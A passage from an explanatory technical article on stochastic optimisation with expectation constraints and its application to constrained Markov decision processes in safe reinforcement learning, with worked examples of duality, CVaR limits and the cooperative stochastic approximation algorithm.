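# Stochastic gradient methods under expectation constraints, and their use in safe reinforcement learning

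## The problem and its terms

Stochastic optimisation is the study of how to minimise an average over random events when that average can't be computed exactly. For example, a delivery firm may want to minimise its average fuel use over days it cannot foresee. Often a second average must also stay within a limit. The firm may have promised that its parcels will arrive no more than ten minutes late on average. A limit on an average that can only be estimated from samples is called an expectation constraint. Such constraints arise in finance, in training classifiers, and in safe reinforcement learning, where they limit the expected cost of unsafe behaviour.

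Lan and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, write the problem as

minimise f(x) = E[F(x, ξ)] over x in X, subject to g(x) = E[G(x, ξ)] ≤ 0.

Here x is the decision, usually a list of numbers, and ξ is the random event. F(x, ξ) is the loss from decision x when event ξ occurs, G(x, ξ) is the cost for the same decision and event, and E is the average over all events. The set X contains the decisions that satisfy the easy restrictions, such as "every number lies between 0 and 2". If the limit is not zero, one can subtract it from G. *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows several constraints, each with its own function.

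The constraint limits only the average, so a decision with g(x) = −0.1 satisfies it even if G(x, ξ) is sometimes far above zero.

### A limit on the worst losses of a portfolio

That last point looks like a serious weakness for anyone who worries about rare disasters, but finance has a partial remedy. An investor who divides capital among several assets wants a high expected return but worries about the bad months. Capping the average loss would achieve little, because a profitable portfolio has a negative average loss. The investor can instead cap the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. With α = 95%, this limits the average of the worst 5% of losses. *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026) describes the idea for a general level.

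This looks like an average over a set of outcomes that itself depends on the portfolio, which would be awkward to sample. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, supplied the technique that removes the difficulty. For a random loss Z,

CVaR(Z) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / (1 − α).

Suppose there are ten equally likely losses of 1, 2, …, 10 and α = 80%. The worst fifth, 9 and 10, averages 9.5. With t = 8, the formula gives 8 + 0.3/0.2 = 9.5, while t = 5 gives 12.5, and no t gives less than 9.5. Because the constraint contains a minimum over t, the investor can choose t together with the portfolio. The constraint then limits a plain expectation. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, extended the technique to problems of this form, where the investor maximises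 expected return under one or more CVaR limits.

### An example in one variable

A much smaller problem makes the definitions concrete, and one can solve it by hand. Let X be the interval from 0 to 2, and let

F(x, ξ) = ½(x − 2 − ξ)², with ξ = +1 or −1 equally likely, and g(x) = ½(x² − 1).

Averaging over the two values of ξ gives f(x) = ½(x − 2)² + ½, which decreases from x = 0 to its unconstrained minimum at x = 2. The constraint permits only x ≤ 1, so the best permitted choice is x\* = 1, with objective value f\* = 1. The constraint function has no noise here, but if we added a random term with mean zero, an observer could learn the function only from samples.

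A stochastic gradient is a random vector whose average is the gradient of the function. In the example, the derivative of F with respect to x is x − 2 − ξ, which equals x − 3 half the time and x − 1 the other half. The average is x − 2, the true slope of f. A single draw of ξ can still give a value far from the true slope. At x = 1, for example, the slope is −1, but a draw gives either −2 or 0. Where a function has a kink, as the CVaR formula does at Z = t, a subgradient replaces the gradient. A subgradient is the slope of any line (or plane) that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it.

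Projected stochastic gradient descent repeats a short step:

x_{k+1} = P_X(x_k − γ_k h_k),

where h_k is a stochastic gradient at x_k, γ_k is the step size, and P_X is the projection onto X, meaning the nearest point of X. From x = 1.5, a draw of ξ = +1 gives the gradient −1.5. A step of size 0.5 lands at 2.25, and the projection moves the point back to 2. For intervals, boxes and balls the projection costs almost nothing.

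The theory relies heavily on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. A convex function also lies on or above all its tangents, so any local minimum is a global one, and a method that uses only local slopes cannot get trapped at a worse local minimum. A function is strongly convex if, for some μ > 0, it lies above each tangent by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact, which guarantees a minimum amount of curvature. Both f and g in the example are strongly convex with μ = 1. The investor's expected return is linear in the portfolio, so it is convex but not strongly convex.

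### The multiplier and Slater's condition

The standard way to bring objective and constraint into one formula is the Lagrangian,

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ g(x), with λ ≥ 0.

The weight λ is called the multiplier, or dual variable. At any permitted x, the term λg(x) is zero or negative, so L(x, λ) ≤ f(x). The minimum of L over x is therefore a lower bound on the best value f\* for every λ ≥ 0. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that in well-behaved convex problems some multiplier λ\* makes this bound equal to f\*. At the solution x\*, this multiplier satisfies f′(x\*) + λ\* g′(x\*) = 0, if x\* is not on the edge of X, and λ\* g(x\*) = 0. The second condition means that the multiplier is zero when the constraint has room to spare, that is, when g(x\*) < 0.

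In the example, f′(1) = −1 and g′(1) = 1, so λ\* = 1. As a check, L(x, 1) = (x − 1)² + 1, which has a minimum value of 1 at x = 1, equal to f\*.

The multiplier also has a meaning as a price. Suppose one loosens the limit from g(x) ≤ 0 to g(x) ≤ δ. The largest permitted x becomes √(1 + 2δ), and the best objective value becomes

3 + δ − 2√(1 + 2δ) ≈ 1 − δ + δ².

For δ = 0.1 this is 0.909, a drop of 0.091. So loosening the limit by a small δ improves the best value by about δ, which is λ\* times δ. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove more generally that where the best value changes smoothly with the limit, its rate of change is −λ\*.

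"Well-behaved" above means, in practice, that Slater's condition holds: some point of X satisfies the constraint with room to spare, g(x) ≤ −ρ for some ρ > 0. The condition is easy to wave through as a technicality, but it does real work, because it limits how large λ\* can be. The argument in Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, takes two lines. Since f\* is the minimum of L(x, λ\*) over X, it cannot exceed the value of L at the Slater point s, which is at most f(s) − λ\*ρ. Rearranging gives

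λ\* ≤ (f(s) − f\*) / ρ.

With s = 0 in the example, ρ = ½ and f(0) = 2.5, so λ\* is at most 3. The true multiplier is 1, so the bound is loose but usable. As the room to spare shrinks to zero, the bound tends to infinity, and the multiplier can too. Minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 on the interval from −1 to 1 leaves no room at all. Only x = 0 is permitted, yet the Lagrangian x + λx² takes negative values for every λ, so no finite multiplier exists.

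### What counts as a solution, and how fast a method finds one

A method that uses only samples returns a random point x̂, which can't be expected to equal x\* exactly. It is usually judged by its optimality gap and its constraint violation. The gap is f(x̂) − f\*, and the violation is the amount by which g(x̂) exceeds zero, or zero if it does not. An ε-solution has an expected gap and an expected violation of at most ε each, where these expectations are over the samples the method draws. Both conditions are needed. At x = 2 in the example, the gap is −0.5, which looks better than optimal, because the point violates the constraint by 1.5.

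Definitions differ across the literature. Abronin and colleagues bound the expected violation, as above, while Lan and Zhou bound E[g(x̂)], which lets slack in one run cancel a violation in another. Consider f(x) = −x and g(x) = x − 1 on the interval from 0 to 2, where the best permitted point is x = 1. A method that returns 0 or 2 with equal probability has an expected gap of zero and E[g(x̂)] = 0, so it satisfies Lan and Zhou's criterion for every ε. Its expected violation is ½, because half of its runs exceed the limit by 1. The difference matters to anyone who will run the method once and rely on the result.

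Theorems then bound the error in terms of the number of steps N. A rate of 1/√N means that the error is at most C/√N for some constant C that does not depend on N. Setting this bound equal to ε gives N = C²/ε², so "a rate of 1/√N" and "1/ε² steps" are equivalent. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps at this rate, but only ten times as many at a rate of 1/N, or 1/ε steps. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, the first rate requires 10,000 steps and the second requires 100.

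The square root comes from averaging, since the mean of N independent samples typically has an error proportional to 1/√N. Zhang and colleagues note that, without an expectation constraint, stochastic gradient methods converge at a rate of 1/√N for convex objectives and 1/N for strongly convex ones that are smooth enough. These rates are the benchmark for methods that must also handle a sampled constraint.

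### Why the ordinary tools do not carry over

Lan and Zhou consider it computationally prohibitive to run projected stochastic gradient descent with projection onto the permitted points, those x in X with g(x) ≤ 0. To project a point y, one must find the closest x in X with E[G(x, ξ)] ≤ 0, which is itself an optimisation problem with an expectation constraint, and it must be solved at every step. In the example, the permitted set is the interval from 0 to 1, and projection is trivial only because the formula for g is known. Given noisy readings of g instead, one would first have to locate the endpoint 1. As Abronin and colleagues stress, one can only estimate from samples whether a point is permitted. If one projects onto X alone, the iterates drift to x = 2, which is not permitted.

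Sample average approximation instead draws a fixed sample ξ₁, …, ξ_N, replaces the expectations with averages over it, and solves the resulting problem with an ordinary solver. The solver goes right up to the sampled limit, which differs from the true one, so its solution can violate the true constraint. If we add noise ζ with mean zero to the constraint of the example, and write ζ̄ for its average over the sample, the sampled constraint is ½(x² − 1) + ζ̄ ≤ 0. When ζ̄ is −0.1, the solver returns x ≈ 1.095, where the true g is 0.1. With symmetric noise, the solution violates the true constraint in about half of all samples, however large N is, although the violation shrinks as N grows. If ζ̄ exceeds ½, which can happen when the sample is small and the noise large, no x satisfies the sampled constraint.

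How large a sample is enough? Wang and Ahmed (2007), in *Sample Average Approximation of Expected Value Constrained Stochastic Programs*, answer this for a finite set X of candidate decisions. They ask that, with probability at least 1 − β, every point that passes the sampled constraint violates the true one by at most ε, and every point with at least ε to spare passes. It suffices that

N ≥ (2σ²/ε²) log(2|X|/β),

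where σ² is the largest variance of G over the candidates and |X| is their number. With σ = 1, a thousand candidates and β = 5%, an error of 0.1 needs about 2,100 samples and an error of 0.01 about 212,000. They prove a similar bound for infinite X.

Wang and Ahmed also tried the approach on a CVaR portfolio chosen from 95 stocks in the S&P 100. The portfolio had to hold 10 to 20 stocks, each making up 5% to 25% of the capital. To get an acceptable answer, they had to solve the problem on 2,000 sampled returns, test the answer on 50,000 fresh ones, and tighten the sampled limit and start again whenever the answer failed. They assumed normally distributed returns so that they could compare the result with an exact formula. With α = 95% and a cap of 10 cents per dollar, the sampled method came within 2.14% of the true optimum. It took 241 seconds, including the time to compute a lower bound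 that certified the answer's quality, while the exact formula took 15. But the formula works only for special distributions, and the whole-number choices about which stocks to hold account for some of the time, so the test is weak evidence of how the approach would compare with a stochastic gradient method.

Tightening does not suit every problem. For constraints that require an average to equal zero, *Sample Average Approximation for Stochastic Programming with Equality Constraints* (2022) relaxes the sampled constraints instead, because without relaxation the solutions need not become feasible and optimal even as the sample grows. Lan and Zhou also object that a solver has to pass through the whole sample at each iteration, and that sample average approximation does not suit settings where data arrive one at a time and the decision must change with each arrival.

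The third familiar tool, and the one practitioners use most readily, is to drop the constraint and minimise f(x) + c g(x) for some fixed weight c. This is the Lagrangian with a guess in place of λ\*. In the example, the minimum lies at x = 2/(1 + c). With c = 1, this gives the correct answer, x = 1. With c = 0.5, it gives x = 1.33, which breaks the limit by 0.39. With c = 3, it gives x = 0.5, which satisfies the limit, but the objective is 1.625 when 1 was attainable. So the method works if one already knows the multiplier, but the multiplier depends on the solution. Lan and Zhou add that without the multiplier one cannot assess the quality of the answer.

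Minimizing a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint may not identify the constrained solution, even when the weight equals the multiplier. For f(x) = −x and g(x) = x − 1 on [0, 2], with the constraint g(x) ≤ 0, the solution is x = 1 and the multiplier is 1. With that weight, the sum equals −1 at every x, so every point minimizes it. With any smaller weight the minimizer is 2, and with any larger weight it is 0.

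Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that tuning c is worse than an ordinary search over a training parameter, because a wrong weight means solving the wrong problem. In the example they reproduce, a neural network had to keep at most half of its parameters, and a systematic search over the weight took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. If the problem is not convex, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution. They show this by minimising cos(x) on the interval from 0 to π/2, subject to a cap on sin(x) somewhere between 0 and 1. Every fixed weight leads to one end of the interval or the other, while the true solution lies inside. They accept penalties for soft preferences, where no particular level has to hold.

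The stochastic gradient methods for this problem use neither an exact projection nor a fixed weight. Switching methods follow the gradient of f when the estimated constraint value is acceptable and the gradient of g when it is not, so they need no multiplier. Primal-dual methods use a weighted sum of f and g and adjust the weight during the run.

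## Safety limits as expected costs

In reinforcement learning, the unknown x is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. An agent, such as a warehouse robot, learns the policy from the results of its actions. At each step it observes a state s, such as its position and speed, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward r(s, a), a number that measures progress on the task, and moves to a new state, partly by chance. If the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state.

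To express safety, the designer adds a second number, the cost c(s, a), which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Most formulations also discount the future, so that a reward or cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

V_r(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] and V_c(π) = E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)].

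The average is over the starting state, the random transitions and the policy's random choices. As a function of the starting state, this expected total is the value function. Discounting can also be interpreted as random stopping. If every step ends the episode with probability 1 − γ, the agent reaches step t with probability γ^t, so the undiscounted total with stopping has the same expectation as the discounted total without it. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) uses a model with random stopping of this kind.

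A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

maximise V_r(π) over policies π, subject to V_c(π) ≤ b.

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued by Routledge in 2021). A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a limit can be a minimum instead of a maximum. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network whose controller maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target.

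This is an expectation constraint. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) write τ for a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in one episode, and C(τ) for its discounted cost. The limit is then E[C(τ)] ≤ b. The policy's parameters correspond to x, the trajectory to ξ, and C(τ) − b to the sampled constraint. One can estimate E[C(τ)] by running the policy many times and averaging the discounted costs. With γ = 0.9 and costs between 0 and 1 at each step, C(τ) lies between 0 and 10, so its standard deviation is at most 5, and 400 runs give a standard error of at most 0.25. Cutting each run off after 100 steps changes C(τ) by less than 0.001.

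Unlike the delivery firm, whose decisions do not change the traffic, the agent gets different trajectories when it changes its policy. Old runs are then no longer fair samples, so the agent needs fresh ones or a statistical correction.

### Fast or slow

Suppose a vehicle has one state and two actions. "Fast" gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while "slow" gives 0 for both. The limit is an expected cost of 0.2 per step. (In discounted problems, multiplying V_c by 1 − γ gives a weighted average cost per step.) If the vehicle goes fast with probability p, its expected reward and cost per step are both p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.2.

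An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Here the only deterministic policies are to always go fast, which breaks the limit, and to always go slow, which earns no reward. The best policy therefore has to randomise between fast and slow.

If a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost replaces the limit, the vehicle maximises (1 − λ)p. The penalty fails as it did for f(x) = −x earlier, because the vehicle always goes fast when λ is below 1 and always goes slow when λ is above 1, and all policies tie at λ = 1.

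*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same failure also occurs in a task where the agent moves between places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place, R₀. From R₀ it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to R₀. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal, and gives each place a third of the time. With one weight for each region, and both weights below 1, the agent maximises its time in R₀ and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both weights equal 1, all policies score the same.

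The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason. Once the weights are fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. But often every optimal policy of the constrained problem randomises, and then that deterministic policy is optimal for the weighted problem without being optimal for the constrained one.

### Counting visits

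A second difficulty is that a policy's value is usually not a concave function of its probabilities. (A function is concave if its negative is convex, and concavity is what one wants when maximising.) Suppose a robot must pass two doors to reach a goal worth 1. It passes the first with probability p and then the second with probability q, and otherwise it stops, so its expected reward is pq. The policies (p, q) = (0, 0) and (1, 1) earn 0 and 1. The policy halfway between them, (½, ½), earns only ¼, but it would earn at least ½ if the value were concave.

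We can avoid this problem by describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let u be the probability that the robot passes the first door and w the probability that it passes both. The expected reward is now w, and the only restrictions are 0 ≤ w ≤ u ≤ 1, so both the objective and the constraints are linear. We can recover the policy from p = u and q = w/u. The midpoint between the two extreme policies is now u = w = ½, which gives p = ½ and q = 1. This robot randomizes only at the first door, and its expected reward is ½.

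The general version uses discounted visit frequencies, also called occupancy or occupation measures:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

They add up to 1 over all states and actions. The reward per step is Σ r(s, a) ν(s, a), and the cost per step is Σ c(s, a) ν(s, a). The frequencies of a real policy also have to balance. For every state s,

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′),

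where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side adds up its starts there and its arrivals from elsewhere. Conversely, any non-negative ν that balances belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ν(s, a) / Σ_a ν(s, a). *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a proof that even a policy with a memory has the same visit frequencies as some policy without one. So an agent in a CMDP gains nothing by remembering the past.

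Maximising the reward under the cost limit and the balance equations is therefore a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the restrictions are linear. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* write it out for the discounted case. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, an early paper in operations research, already put linear conditions on long-run visit frequencies. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the programme has 10,000 unknowns and 1,001 restrictions, which is easy for a modern solver. But a robot arm with ten joints and 100 positions per joint has 10²⁰ states, and the solver also needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. In practice, the agent still has to search over policy parameters, and that problem is not convex.

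### Why the duality gap is zero, and when it is not

The linear programme still matters for such an agent because it guarantees that CMDPs have zero duality gap under mild conditions. For every multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximising the Lagrangian V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b) over policies gives an upper bound on the highest reward the constraint permits. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and that reward, and it can be positive when a problem is not convex.

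Let R(b) be the best reward under cost limit b. Given the best policies for two limits, an agent that tosses a fair coin before it starts to choose which one to follow has visit frequencies halfway between theirs. Some single policy has those same frequencies, so its reward and cost are also halfway between. That policy satisfies the middle limit, so the best reward there is at least as high, which makes R a concave function. A concave function has a straight line that touches it at b and lies on or above it everywhere else. If λ\* is the slope of that line, a policy with cost C has a reward of at most R(C), which is at most R(b) + λ\*(C − b). Subtracting λ\*(C − b) from both sides shows that the Lagrangian at λ\* never exceeds R(b) for any policy, and the best policy under limit b attains this bound.

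Slater's condition keeps the slope λ\* finite. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove the theorem along these lines for continuous states and actions, assuming Slater's condition and bounded rewards. Altman (1998) had already shown the core of the result in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proving that two matching linear programmes have no gap between them for countable states.

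For the vehicle, the maximised Lagrangian is 1 − 0.8λ when λ is at most 1 and 0.2λ when it is larger. Its lowest value is 0.2, at λ = 1, which equals the best permitted reward. R(b) equals b for every limit between 0 and 1, so the slope is 1 everywhere. A limit of 0.7 therefore has the same multiplier as a limit of 0.2, and the designer's choice of limit cannot be recovered from the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues concluded that one can solve the constrained problem through its multipliers. The monitoring example, which the same four researchers published in 2021, qualifies this conclusion by showing that the right multiplier gives the best value, but recovering the policy can be as hard as the original problem.

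A neural network cannot represent every policy, so a small duality gap can return. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state to within a total difference of ε, Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by (B₀ + ‖λ‖B) ε/(1 − γ). Here B₀ and B bound the reward and the constraint signals, and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. With B₀, B and ‖λ‖ equal to 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 on a scale where total reward can reach 100. They tested this on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they maximised the Lagrangian exactly at each stage, the gap effectively vanished. It grew when they forced blocks of neighbouring squares to share one action rule, and with very large blocks the agent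 failed to learn the task. They acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet the assumption about matching any policy, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a bell curve over speeds cannot represent a policy of going fast one time in five and slowly otherwise.

Each step of the proof needs an assumption, and the result may fail without it. For example, the coin toss isn't available if policies must be deterministic. The vehicle's best deterministic policy earns 0 while the bound stays at 0.2, which leaves a gap of 0.2. Montenegro and colleagues report that real applications often require deterministic policies for reliability and traceability. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*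 proves this by turning a map of N towns into an MDP that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its home town. A deterministic policy has a value of exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) only if it first returns home after N steps, having visited every town once, and finding such a tour is a classic hard problem.

If reward and cost have different discount factors, a single set of visit frequencies no longer describes both. Uncertainty about the model also breaks the linearity. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval and the designer plans for the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the interval shrinks to a point. The gap can also be positive when several agents share a constraint.

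### Would a single reward be enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If it is right, a separate cost is unnecessary, and the designer should work harder on the reward instead. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* also considers a softer reading of the hypothesis, as advice that researchers will make the fastest progress if they concentrate on problems with one objective.

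The fast/slow example is a counterexample to the strict version, as long as the reward depends only on the current state and action. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that no reward that stays fixed over time can express a broad class of problems that includes CMDPs. A designer with a constant exchange rate between speed and harm would want always fast or always slow, or would not care. Someone who really wants 20%, and would object to 21%, does not have such a rate, so a defender of the strict version cannot explain that person's limit as a crude stand-in for one.

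The reward hypothesis is easier to defend if the state can be extended. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the current multiplier to what the agent observes, and train the agent on a single weighted reward for all values of the multiplier. When the agent is running, a separate rule raises the multiplier whenever a requirement is not being met. One reward is therefore enough for training, but the rule that updates the multiplier now enforces the limit. Bowling, Martin and colleagues take a similar view in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, where they try to specify the conditions goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

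In practice, the better argument for limits is that people can state them. "At most one collision per thousand deliveries" is in units that an engineer can measure and a regulator can check. A penalty weight is in units of reward per collision, and Paternain and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward relation between the weight and the resulting behaviour. The weight also depends on how the designer scales the reward. If the reward for going fast doubles, the critical weight moves from 1 to 2, but the limit and the best policy don't change. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL* motivates constraints with cases from OpenAI and the games company Ubisoft in which hand-written rewards led to unforeseen behaviour. These cases show that rewards are hard to write, but they are weaker evidence for constraints, because someone has to write the cost function too.

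### What an average lets through

Suppose the vehicle's sensor misses half of all unsafe events. Going fast then has a recorded cost of 0.5, so the agent goes fast 40% of the time, and the true cost is twice the limit. If the sensor never detects some way of going fast, the agent will use it all the time, the recorded cost will be zero, and the theory above provides no way to detect the problem.

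Even with a perfect sensor, safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two starting places, left and right, in which only the first step counts. The agent receives an objective reward and a safety reward, and the safety reward must average at least zero. Episodes that start on the right receive 1 on both. On the left, the agent can stay and receive 0 on both, or move and receive 1 on the objective but −1 on safety. When half of the episodes start on the left, the agent may always move. When three quarters do, the best policy moves a third of the time, so that the violations exactly offset the safety reward from the episodes on the right. If the owner then uses this policy at a site where every episode starts on the left, the average safety reward falls to −⅓. The same offsetting can occur when a language model's harm is averaged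 over prompts.

Discounting also lets the agent meet the limit by delaying harm. With γ = 0.9, a vehicle that goes slow for 16 steps and fast after that has a discounted cost of 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.185 per step, which is within the limit of 0.2. One remedy is to limit the expected cost at each step separately. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this formulation with six others.

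Rare disasters are the most serious objection. Consider three delivery robots and four possible limits on the cost of an episode.

| Limit | Steady wear: cost 1 every time | Frequent scrapes: cost 3 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | Rare crash: cost 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 1, passes | 0.3, passes | 1, passes |
| Probability of a cost above 1 at most 5% | 0%, passes | 10%, fails | 1%, passes |
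| CVaR at 95% at most 5 | 1, passes | 3, passes | 20, fails |
| Cost never above 1 | passes | fails | fails |

All three robots satisfy the expected-cost limit. The limit does restrict disasters somewhat, because if costs are never negative and average at most 1, a cost of 100 or more can occur in at most 1% of episodes. The crashing robot is exactly at that bound. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require a limit of 0.1, which the two robots that never crash would also fail. Rare crashes also make the expected cost harder to estimate. The crashing robot has a 37% chance of not crashing in 100 test episodes, and its estimated cost would then be zero.

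A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event. In the table it rules out the scrapes and allows the crashes, because it doesn't account for severity. Wachi and colleagues call the version that covers a whole episode quite challenging to solve directly, and report that most work approximates it or makes strong assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. One approximation caps the expected number of steps in unsafe states, which is never smaller than the probability of entering one. This number is an ordinary expected cost, but capping it can be far too strict. If an agent that enters an unsafe state typically stays for ten steps, a cap of 0.05 allows only 0.5% of episodes to include an unsafe state. Another option is to add a flag to the state that records whether the agent has been in an unsafe state, and assign a cost of 1 to the first entry only. The expected undiscounted cost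 then equals the probability of entering an unsafe state, but after the first entry the constraint gives the agent no further reason to be careful.

CVaR, here taken over the worst 5% of episodes, accounts for the crashes, but it is harder to handle here than in a portfolio. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula compares the total cost of an episode with a threshold t, so the agent's state has to include its running total. Randomising between policies can also raise the CVaR. Take one policy that always costs 5, and another that costs 25 in 1% of episodes and otherwise nothing. Each has a CVaR of exactly 5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has a CVaR of 7, because its worst 5% of episodes include all those that cost 25, and the rest cost 5. The zero duality gap relied on this kind of randomisation, so it is no longer guaranteed. For a fixed t the constraint is a plain expectation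 again, and one can search over t, but this requires solving many problems. The estimates are also noisier, because only one episode in twenty falls in the tail.

An almost-sure constraint requires the limit to hold with probability 1. Only the robot with steady wear satisfies it. For catastrophic costs, this may be what people mean by safety. However, no number of clean test runs can establish that the constraint holds, so one needs reliable knowledge of how the system behaves. Wachi and colleagues relate the strictest versions to control barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region. Almost-sure constraints also violate Slater's condition. If g(π) is 1 minus the probability of staying within the limit, it is never negative, so no policy can satisfy the constraint strictly and the usual bound on the multiplier does not apply.

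A designer who wants to keep the linear programme can give each kind of harm its own expected-cost limit, for instance at most 0.1 scrapes and 0.0001 crashes per episode. The duality result covers several limits at once, and a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes would violate the crash limit even if all its other episodes were harmless. But at the permitted rate, an agent would need about 100,000 episodes to observe ten crashes. For harms that rare, it would have to learn mostly from simulation or near misses, and the limit's reliability would depend on the quality of the simulator or the definition of a near miss. A limit on the finished policy also does not by itself restrict what the agent does while it is still learning.

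## Cooperative stochastic approximation

Switching methods alternate between lowering the objective and lowering the constraint function. Polyak proposed the idea in *A general method for solving extremal problems* (1967) for functions that can be evaluated exactly. Lan and Zhou adapted it to gradients and constraint values that come from samples, and called their method cooperative stochastic approximation (CSA). Their paper first appeared in 2016 and was published in a journal in 2020. "Stochastic approximation" is an older name for methods that take one small step per random sample.

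### Polyak's switching method

Polyak described his method again in a survey of Soviet research for Lemarechal and Mifflin's *Nonsmooth Optimization* (1978). The functions f and g are convex but may have kinks, and X is easy to project onto. At each step, the method evaluates g at the current point. If the value is at most zero, it moves against a subgradient of f, and otherwise against a subgradient of g. It then projects the result back onto X. If there are several constraints, Polyak merges them into one, for instance by letting g(x) be the largest of their values at x.

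A step against a subgradient can increase the function. For example, with f(x) = |x| and a constant step size of 1, a run that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and −0.7 forever. Polyak therefore lets the step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so that the run can still cover any distance. He reports in his survey that the switching method converges under this condition, but gives no rate. For the unconstrained version, Polyak notes that the method cannot in general converge faster than the step sizes shrink.

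*About some works of Boris Polyak on convergence of gradient methods* (2023) credits Polyak with the idea and attributes the continuing interest in such methods to how little memory each iteration takes, which matters for very large problems. Polyak's survey mentions a stochastic version that A. M. Gupal published in 1974. In 2016, Lan and Zhou claimed a bound on the number of steps as their new contribution.

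### The algorithm, line by line

The user chooses a starting point x₁ in X, a number of steps N, step sizes γ_k and tolerances η_k. Step k then has three parts.

1. Estimate g(x_k), and call the estimate Ĝ_k. If g has a known formula, Ĝ_k is simply g(x_k). Otherwise it is an average of G(x_k, ξ) over fresh samples.
2. If Ĝ_k ≤ η_k, draw a sample ξ_k and let h_k be F′(x_k, ξ_k), a stochastic gradient of the objective. If not, let h_k be G′(x_k, ξ_k), a stochastic gradient of the constraint.
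3. Move to x_{k+1} = P_X(x_k − γ_k h_k).

Write B for the set of steps that followed the objective. After N steps, the method returns

x̄ = Σ_{k in B} γ_k x_k / Σ_{k in B} γ_k,

the weighted average of the points at which it took an objective step. With a constant step size this is the plain average of those points.

There are three differences from Polyak's method. CSA works with sampled gradients and, where necessary, sampled constraint values. Its test allows a positive tolerance, while Polyak's compares g(x_k) with zero. And CSA returns an average of selected points, while Polyak's convergence result is about the sequence of points itself. (Lan and Zhou also allow other measures of distance than the usual one in the projection step, but nothing below depends on this.)

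### Six steps by hand

In the one-variable example from the first section, f(x) = ½(x − 2)² + ½, g(x) = ½(x² − 1), and the solution is x\* = 1 with f\* = 1. The sampled slope of the objective is x − 3 when ξ = +1 and x − 1 when ξ = −1. The slope of g is x. Suppose a run starts at 0.8 with step size 0.25 and tolerance 0.1, and the draws of ξ for the objective steps are +1, −1 and +1.

| Step | x | g(x) | Function followed | Slope used | Next x |
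|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | −0.180 | objective | −2.200 | 1.350 |
| 2 | 1.350 | 0.411 | constraint | 1.350 | 1.013 |
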